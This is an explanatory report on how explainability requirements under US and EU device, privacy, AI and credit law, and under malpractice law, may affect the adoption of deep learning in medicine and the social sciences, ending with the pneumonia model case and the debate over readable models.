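# Explainability requirements and the adoption of deep learning in medicine and the social sciences

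## What explainability means and how it could affect adoption

Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why a computer model produced a given output. It matters most for deep learning, whose models often predict well but do not come with reasons for their outputs. Doctors are expected to justify diagnoses to patients, and social scientists are expected to defend findings to reviewers. Many writers on artificial intelligence conclude that the lack of explanations slows the adoption of deep learning in such fields.

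Papers differ in how strongly they claim that opacity hinders adoption. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, called it one of the primary obstacles to wide adoption in medical diagnosis and therapy. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), a study of heart specialists' views, opens with much the same statement. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, wrote more cautiously that implementation in medicine has been slow "partly" because of a lack of transparency. All three statements come from an abstract or an introduction, where authors tend to put what they take for granted. Testing the claim requires breaking it into parts and defining some terms.

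### How a deep network gets from input to output

A deep network is a model made of many layers of numerical weights. Its input is a list of numbers. For example, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three values per pixel, becomes a list of 786,432 numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. In symbols, a layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the table of weights, b the constants and f the simple function. The list h is then the input to the next layer. The last layer might give a single number between 0 and 1, which a hospital reads as the probability of pneumonia.

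A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights, usually starting from random values. The program compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. It repeats this process over a large set of examples. Nothing in the procedure requires a weight to correspond to an idea that a radiologist or a sociologist would recognise.

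A developer can print a deep network's weights, but the printout doesn't explain why the network produced a particular output. There are too many weights to read: AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that is small by present standards, has 62 million, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020). The weights are also harder to interpret than those in logistic regression, a standard statistical model, where each weight has a fixed effect. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of heart attack risk in which a history of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) multiplies the odds of a heart attack by about four if the other variables stay the same. In a deep network, the effect of a weight depends on the units before it and all the weights after it, so raising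 it may increase the predicted risk for one patient and reduce it for another. A user could recompute the network's output for a chest X-ray by hand and still not know whether it depended on the lung or on a mark at the edge of the film.

A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term for both proprietary calculations and those too complicated for a human to understand. The remedies differ because publishing the formula of a secret risk score might make it clear, but a reader still couldn't understand a deep network from its published weights.

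### What counts as an explanation

*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) finds that researchers use several definitions of explainability and do not agree on what makes an explanation of medical AI adequate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator (MHRA) do define their terms in their joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. "Logic" is information about how a device reached a result, and "explainability" is the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand. "Transparency" is broader and also covers a device's intended use, development and performance.

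*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes techniques that show how a model works from those that provide other information about it. A readable model's own structure shows how it works. For example, when a doctor uses a chart to add points for age, blood pressure and smoking, the sum both gives the prediction and explains it. A post-hoc explanation comes from separate software applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. One example is a saliency map, a heat map that colours the part of a chest X-ray that most raised a network's pneumonia score. Saliency maps are a type of feature attribution, which scores each input for its contribution to one output. Other tools find similar past cases or the smallest change in the input that would have changed the result.

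Fan and colleagues point out that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself. Every such explanation therefore leaves something out, and the user often cannot tell what. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start.

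"Readable" can mean more than one thing, though. In the strict sense, a model is readable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the output in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees for this reason. In a looser sense, each part only has to make sense on its own. Lipton observed that a regression with thousands of variables, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Zhang and colleagues would still call the deep tree interpretable, in the way that the Linux source code is, even if it overwhelms the reader. The strict sense is probably the one that matters to a clinician with ten minutes per patient.

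Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a patient's predicted risk is high (she is over 75 and has atrial fibrillation). A global explanation covers the whole model, for example by showing that age and earlier angina affect the predicted risk most across all patients. Alattal and colleagues compare this to what doctors already do when they explain how a disease works in general and then why they think a particular patient has it. The two kinds of explanation can reveal different faults. Lipton retells the case of a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. A global explanation would reveal that pattern, but a local explanation for a patient without asthma might not.

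The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility causes the most confusion. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, stressed that an explanation can have either without the other. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, give the medical example of a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights the background would be faithful but implausible to a radiologist. Conversely, a heat map that highlights the lung in a pneumonia case will look plausible even if the network relied on something else.

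Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that nobody can judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also warn that a readable design cannot be assumed faithful until someone has tested it, and that faithfulness comes in degrees. The same difficulty applies to language models, which can fluently explain their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats testing these explanations as an open problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect measures that can give conflicting results.

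An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

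### Who asks for reasons

According to Lipton, people want reasons even from an accurate model if its score on test data fails to capture something they care about, such as fairness, safety under new conditions, or causes. People care about different things, so Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* that one should always ask to whom a system is interpretable. Six audiences matter for medicine and social science.

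Developers want to find and fix faults, and a technical explanation is enough for this. If an explanation suggests that a model performs badly for one group because the training data included too few of its members, the developer can collect more data.

A regulator has to decide whether a product is safe for everyone it will be used on, which calls for an account of the whole model. According to *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022), regulators and auditors also need to see the training data and the medical practices built into the system. Alattal and colleagues report that in the expert group the MHRA convened, regulators preferred simpler models where performance was comparable, while clinicians cared more about overall performance and whether a regulator had approved the device.

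The hospital management that buys a system has less use for the explanation itself. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) studied a deep network under development that predicts how long intensive-care patients will need to stay, to help staff decide whom to move to another ward. They report that management wants to know that clinicians will accept the system and that it complies with the law.

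A clinician has to decide whether to follow a particular prediction for a particular patient, often within minutes. Hummel and colleagues describe a dangerous case in which the network predicts a short remaining stay for someone who is very ill. The explanation should help the clinician notice such an error. The kind of explanation that helps will vary by specialty. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) suggests that an endoscopist may need the location of a lesion, and a pathologist may need evidence traceable to the tissue.

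Patients need a plain-language explanation of what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options. They may also want grounds to challenge a decision. Tomsett and colleagues could not quite settle whether the doctor or the patient decides on treatment, and the answer affects how much explanation the patient should get.

Finally, a journal reviewer wants to judge whether a result supports a claim about the world. Zhang and colleagues reason that a network that outperforms older models must have learned some unknown regularity, and that scientists want to identify it. The reviewer has to ask whether that regularity is real and whether the author is presenting a correlation as a cause.

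No single explanation is likely to serve all six. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formal documentation regulators and auditors may demand can conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

### Four levels of adoption

"Adoption" is as loose a word as "explanation". It can refer to four different decisions, by different people, which leave different traces.

| Level | Who decides | What would show it |
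|---|---|---|
| Approval | A regulator, or the maker and an inspection body under the regulator's rules | An entry in a register of authorised devices |
| Purchase | Hospital management or another buyer | Contracts and budgets |
| Routine use | The staff of a ward or practice | Logs of how often they run the model |
| Acceptance of single recommendations | The clinician with one case at hand | A decision that follows the model's output |

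Evidence about one level may not apply to another. Hospitals may not buy an approved device, doctors may never use software their hospital has bought, and doctors who use it every day may overrule it whenever it disagrees with them. An experiment that shows every participant a model's advice measures acceptance, but not whether they would have consulted the model on a busy shift. An explanation could even help a device gain approval but lower its acceptance among clinicians, by showing them how weak the grounds for some predictions are.

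Clinicians over-rely on a model when they follow it even though it is wrong. A simple count of accepted recommendations treats these errors as successes, so a higher count is not always better. Hummel and colleagues therefore set "appropriate reliance" as the goal, meaning that clinicians should follow the system when it is correct and their own judgement when it is not.

The levels fit social science only loosely. No agency licenses statistical methods, so the closest equivalent to approval is peer review. Purchase hardly matters where the software is free. The share of published studies that use deep networks is a fair measure of routine use, and acceptance means that other researchers treat a result as evidence.

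### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the claim that explanation requirements slow deep learning, and that explanation tools speed it up, has four links:

1. A legal, professional or scientific duty to give reasons exists.
2. Deep networks cannot meet that duty unaided.
3. This delays or prevents their use.
4. Explanation tools remove the obstacle.

Whether a duty to explain exists depends on the exact wording of statutes, device rules, professional codes and journal policies. For example, the FDA and its partners recommend providing a device's logic "when this information is available and easily understood", so a company could follow that advice without explaining any of its device's outputs.

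To show that deep networks cannot meet an explainability requirement unaided, we have to compare what the requirement demands with what a network and its documentation can supply. This comparison rests mostly on legal and philosophical argument. If a regulator accepts validation, meaning tests of accuracy and effects on new cases, up to clinical trials, a network may meet the requirement without any explanation. But accuracy figures will not be enough if a patient has a right to know the grounds for a particular decision.

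The hardest claim to establish is that explainability requirements delay adoption. Surveys and interviews record the reasons practitioners give, while counts of approvals, purchases and publications record what they did. Neither isolates the effect of explainability, because a hospital may hold off over cost, liability, workflow or weak validation and still tell an interviewer that the reason was the model's opacity. Formal models can show how a requirement would change the incentives of developers and buyers, but not how large the effect is in practice. The best evidence would come from comparing settings that differ in their explanation requirements but in little else.

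Researchers can use technical tests to check whether a tool's explanations are faithful to the model, controlled experiments to check whether people decide differently or better with them, and studies inside working organisations to check whether anything changes in routine use. A tool can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. If its explanations are plausible but unfaithful, it might raise acceptance without meeting the duty to give reasons. Clinicians might also favour a model with explanations simply because they like having them, even where no such duty had held back adoption.

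## What laws and regulators require

US and EU laws require the makers and users of software to give specific information to specific people, but they do not ban deep networks from medicine for being opaque. A company can meet some of these requirements with a document about its test results, while others entitle an individual to the reasons for a particular decision. How hard it is to comply may therefore vary from one law to another, even for the same network.

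### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device in US law, and its maker may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's reading of that exemption, which has four criteria. A program has to meet all of them:

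1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

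The criteria are law, and the guidance is non-binding advice on how the FDA applies them. The agency published it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version. The new version moved most of the warnings about urgent decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, but The National Law Review reported that some of the old wording remained. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January, and the revision history describes the change as a minor correction that deletes a reference to time-critical decisions.

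Criterion 4 is the closest thing to an explanation requirement in US device law. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by stating the software's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, what data they used and what clinical studies found. The output should give the doctor relevant facts about the individual patient and identify any missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary.

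Much of that is ordinary documentation. A maker may even describe its general approach as "AI/ML techniques", so deep networks are not excluded in principle. One of the FDA's examples shows where they could fail. A program reads a patient's record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision isn't urgent, and the labelling identifies the intended users and patients. The FDA would still treat the program as a device, only because it fails Criterion 4. The maker has not adequately disclosed which information the program takes from the record. Doctors also cannot find out whether the development and validation data were independent, how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

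Better documentation would fix the faults about inputs and data. Naming the key variables is harder when the model is a deep network, because they cannot be read from its weights. A feature attribution method could list them, but the guidance includes no test of whether such a list is faithful to the model. The law firm Covington complains that the FDA announced the new guidance as being about AI but never squarely addressed how AI products could meet the criteria. A developer who wants the exemption for a deep network has to guess how much explanation is enough.

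Software that fails any of the criteria can still reach the market, but it is regulated as a device. Its maker generally has to show that it is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. No general device rule requires an explanation of each output. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises investors to expect device oversight of software that "obscures its logic". A company with opaque software may therefore have to spend time and money on a review, and it risks enforcement if it sells without one.

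For much of medical deep learning, though, explanations cannot exempt a product from regulation as a device. Criterion 1 excludes any software that analyses a medical image from the exemption, and the FDA reads "image" broadly enough to cover X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and photographs of skin taken for a medical purpose. A network that finds lung nodules is a device however well its outputs are explained, and so is one that detects an irregular heartbeat from an electrocardiogram. Criterion 4 therefore cannot be what delays these products.

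An alarm for sepsis or stroke also remains a device, whatever its screen displays, because the FDA considers a doctor facing a time-critical decision unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency worries about automation bias, by which it means both following bad advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the FDA still supports this concern with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute, and that physicians make urgent decisions all the time. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the program meets the other criteria. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency will oversee it as a device.

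Software for patients also falls outside the exemption, since Criterion 3 covers only advice to professionals. That leaves non-urgent software that works from ordinary record data and advises a doctor or nurse. Makers of such software can gain an advantage by explaining their models' recommendations.

### A disclosure rule that is about to end

Hospitals also buy predictive tools as part of their electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, the HTI-1 rule required certified software that offered a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes" describing the tool. These included who built and funded it, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how it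 would be maintained and monitored (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this set of information, often called a model card, to a nutrition label.

*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) sets out the nine categories of attributes, none of which required developers to explain why a particular patient received a particular score. HTI-1 required transparency in the broad sense that the FDA and its partners use. A developer could comply by describing the tool and reporting its validation, so a deep network could satisfy the rule without any explanation tool.

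This duty is about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the source attributes end on 28 December. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, but still drops the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends developers' duties to manage the risks of these tools and to keep the information about them up to date.

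ONC's reasons bear on whether such requirements slow adoption. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule added that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the burden of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. In its point about investment, ONC itself claims that information requirements hold AI back, but it offers little measurement to support this. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole deregulation package, much of which concerns older record-keeping functions, and it counts compliance costs rather than tools that nobody built or bought.

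Most people who commented on the proposal opposed dropping the cards. Some said the main readers had always been the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety, not clinicians on a ward. If they are right, low readership among clinicians is weak evidence of whether the cards helped hospitals decide what to buy. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. But many of the tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's device review, so for those the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal safeguard left.

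### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes much closer to giving individuals a right to reasons. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to such decisions obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether those words amounted to a right to an explanation.

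The EU's highest court settled the point in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Her credit score was in fact good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, and another court then asked what the company would have to provide.

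The EU Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR includes a right to an explanation, because the right is meant to let people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding how those decisions were made. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. According to datenschutz notizen, abstract explanations and general principles are therefore not enough.

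The Court also held that a company cannot simply give the customer a complex formula, such as an algorithm, because she could not use it to understand her own case. A detailed description of every step in the process is not enough either, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. According to Mondaq, earlier European guidelines had treated disclosure of the full algorithm as unnecessary, and the Court went further by finding it insufficient on its own.

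Under the ruling, a company cannot explain a deep network's output by publishing the weights or a log of the millions of multiplications behind it. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", not just give a plausible account of the model, and it must be short and clear enough for a lay person. These requirements are in tension because any short account of a large network leaves something out. The judges did not say how much a company may omit.

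The Court suggested one useful form of explanation, which is to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the company could rerun the model with a higher income and find that the application would have passed. It can do this even if nobody understands the model's weights. The Court said only that such a counterfactual could be appropriate, so a single one may not always be enough.

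Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that claims this must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever trade secrets are involved. Secrecy is therefore no longer an automatic defence for companies whose models are black boxes only because they keep them secret.

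Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a medical decision usually falls outside it if a doctor considers a network's output and then makes up her own mind. A hospital cannot rely on a doctor's token approval, however. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on the score. By analogy, software that ranks patients for an operation might come within Article 22 if staff almost always follow the ranking, but the credit cases do not settle that question for medicine. Where Article 22 does apply, violating it can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

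### Three articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as "high-risk". Patients' rights differ depending on which of two routes puts a system in this class. The first route covers products, or their safety components, that already need an outside inspection under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. This includes most diagnostic software, because the medical device rules usually require an independent body to assess it. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment, health insurance pricing, eligibility for public benefits and healthcare services, and emergency patient triage.

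Article 13 applies to high-risk systems from both routes. It requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to make its operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a system with no such ability. A provider could argue that error rates, warnings and guidance on reading a score are enough to let a doctor interpret the output, and the text doesn't clearly rule this out.

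Article 14 covers human oversight, again for both routes. It requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, and override or stop the system. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't require any particular one. A hospital needs staff who can tell when to disregard the network. Validation results help by showing for which patients the network tends to fail, but they don't show whether it is failing now.

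Of the three, only Article 86 gives a right to the affected person. Someone who believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike under Article 22 of the GDPR, it need not be solely automated, so the right still applies when a doctor is involved.

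The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. A patient whose emergency triage depended on a high-risk system could request an explanation, but a patient whose cancer a diagnostic network missed generally could not, because that network is classed as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The Act does require that hospitals receive information about such diagnostic networks, which are the most familiar use of deep learning in medicine.

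Most of these duties have not started yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that the EU adopted in 2026 moved the start of obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Obligations for Annex I products, including medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. Annex III systems already on the market by the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the Act's duties where sector laws already contain equivalent AI rules, which could reduce what device makers have to do.

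It is less clear whether the delay extends to Article 86. Orrick does not list the article among the changes. It is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, which generally applied from 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, people have had the right since then. But it may be hard to use before December 2027, because the deployer's duty to tell people that an Annex III system is involved belongs to the high-risk chapter. People are unlikely to ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about.

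Providers and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind anyone, so they cannot have directly delayed a hospital's use of deep networks up to 2026. Companies may still have held back because they expected the rules to apply, but that claim would need its own evidence.

### Reasons for refusing credit

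American lenders have had a stricter duty for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "too many recent credit inquiries" can be a sufficient reason without an explanation of how the inquiries affected the score.

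The commentary also describes a method for finding the reasons, which works well for older scoring systems that add up an applicant's points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. If an applicant earned 10 points for length of employment where those people averaged 30, and 18 for existing debt where they averaged 20, the lender would list length of employment first. A deep network does not produce separate points for each factor, so a lender would have to estimate the factors' contributions with an explanation tool.

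In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that oversees the rule, told lenders that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. The CFPB thus requires explanations to be faithful to the model, a requirement the FDA does not spell out for medical software.

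The CFPB has since retreated from much of its earlier guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025. In November 2025 it also proposed narrowing parts of Regulation B, mainly on indirect discrimination, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes. Neither step repealed the duty to give reasons, which is in the statute itself, and lenders must still comply with it in 2026. An applicant can sue for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. US law has no similar general duty to give reasons for a medical diagnosis, although health insurers often have to give specific reasons when they refuse to pay for treatment.

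Researchers face even fewer legal requirements to explain their models. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions about individuals. A sociologist who uses a deep network to sort a million newspaper articles by topic has no legal duty to explain how it sorts them. If a welfare office used a similar network to decide who receives benefits, both laws could apply. Any pressure social scientists feel to explain their models comes from their own disciplines.

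### When a patient sues

Malpractice law does not explicitly require anyone to explain an algorithm, but it may influence doctors more than any device rule does. In a typical negligence case, the patient has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so what follows mostly applies the general rule.

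Suppose a network recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the doctor follows the advice and it harms the patient, she will have to justify departing from normal practice. If she gives the normal dose instead, she is fairly safe legally, even if the higher dose would have been better for the patient. The law thus gives her a reason to use the network only when it confirms what she would have done anyway. This makes doctors less likely to accept individual recommendations, especially when the network might add something new.

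An explanation can help a doctor defend her decision if it points to something she can verify. If the software attributes a high dose to a laboratory result showing that the patient clears the drug unusually fast, she can check the result and defend the dose on medical grounds. Without such an explanation, she can only point to the network's accuracy. Under English law since the *Bolitho* case of 1997, a doctor cannot rely on the support of other experts unless their opinion has a logical basis. The software's accuracy might count as a logical basis if good trials support it, but doctors would probably not want to be the first to test that argument in court.

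Explanations can also increase a doctor's risk of liability. If an explanation showed that the network had relied on an outdated test and she followed its advice anyway, the patient's lawyer will ask why she ignored the warning. Rejecting the network's advice may not remain legally safe either. Once competent doctors routinely use a well-validated network, a doctor who overrules it without good reason could fall below the standard of care. The risk of liability would then encourage doctors to adopt the network, with or without explanations.

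Makers face a separate risk under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Even then, technical complexity may make it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove a defect. In that case, if the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume it, and the company has to rebut the presumption. Opacity can therefore count against a manufacturer, although it would ordinarily protect one by making fault hard to prove. Good validation records would help the company's defence, and a faithful explanation of the disputed output might help too.

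### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who receives the information | Content required | Can validation stand in for explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption, Criterion 4 | Health professional | Purpose, inputs, data, study results and the patient-specific basis of the recommendation | Only partly, but a maker can go through device review instead |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Users of certified record software | 31 attributes of the tool, including its validation | Yes, since no single output needs explaining |
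| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Person subject to a solely automated decision | Which data the system used and how, in concise and intelligible form | No |
| AI Act, Article 13, from 2027 or 2028 | Deployer, such as a hospital | Instructions, accuracy, limits and help in interpreting outputs | Largely, though the limits are untested |
| AI Act, Article 14, from 2027 or 2028 | Staff who oversee the system | Means to understand, interpret and override it | Partly |
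| AI Act, Article 86, probably since August 2026 | Person affected by a decision based on an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| US credit law | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | No |
| Malpractice law | Court, if a patient sues | Evidence that the care met the professional standard | Possibly, if relying on the tool was reasonable |

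## Arguments for and against making explanation a condition of use

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, but decided not to try it on patients because they couldn't tell what it had learned. People on both sides of the debate about requiring explanations still argue over that decision.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to estimate each patient's risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers compared methods by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On another, the network led by only about 0.02.

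The researchers also tried a method that produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but readable. One rule, which Lipton retells, was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk below that of other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home.

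The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without the asthma variable, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate them as low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

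In this case, opacity kept a neural network out of a clinical trial. No law required the researchers to hold it back; they made their own judgement about safety. This is only one case, and the network was much smaller than today's deep networks. Caruana, who had worked on the project, published this account two decades later in a paper promoting a readable alternative.

That alternative adds up a separate risk curve for each variable and a few for pairs of variables. On 14,199 patients from the dataset where the network's lead over logistic regression was small, the alternative scored 0.857 and logistic regression scored 0.843, so it recovered most of that lead. Caruana and colleagues give no result for the dataset where the network led by 0.09.

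The new model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the old network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. If that is right, the researchers had good reason to worry about patterns they couldn't see.

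Critics reply that the asthma prediction is wrong only for some purposes, since it correctly describes who dies under the usual care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. He adds that learning the pattern makes a model more accurate on the test data, because the test patients received the same intensive care. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore not have revealed the problem.

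The critics propose recording which treatments patients received and validating a model only for the decision it will support. With good enough treatment data, even a simple model could learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. They add that every patient's outcome reflects treatment, so correcting the asthma weight alone does not produce an estimate of untreated risk. Caruana and colleagues themselves warn against reading their curves as causal, since adding or removing variables would change the curves. A doctor who corrects the asthma weight must get the right value from medical knowledge because the data do not contain it.

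### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is often a myth. Her evidence is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns measure recognisable things, such as age or blood pressure. She finds that when such data are carefully prepared, deep networks often do no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models and correcting the data improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

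In the pneumonia data, for example, the new model's risk curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently coded all those rates as zero, meaning normal. A developer who looked only at the accuracy score could easily have missed this.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models, based on what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy on a given dataset is close to the best. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so the set may be large. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a readable model, though this is not guaranteed. Rudin concedes that finding one can take heavy computation and expertise that many organisations lack.

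Her case is weaker for images, where a single pixel has no meaning of its own. She points to networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but not why it judged them similar, because it also learned its measure of similarity from data. Results on bird photographs are also weak evidence about X-rays. The dispute about accuracy is therefore least settled for medical images, where hospitals have the most reason to want deep learning.

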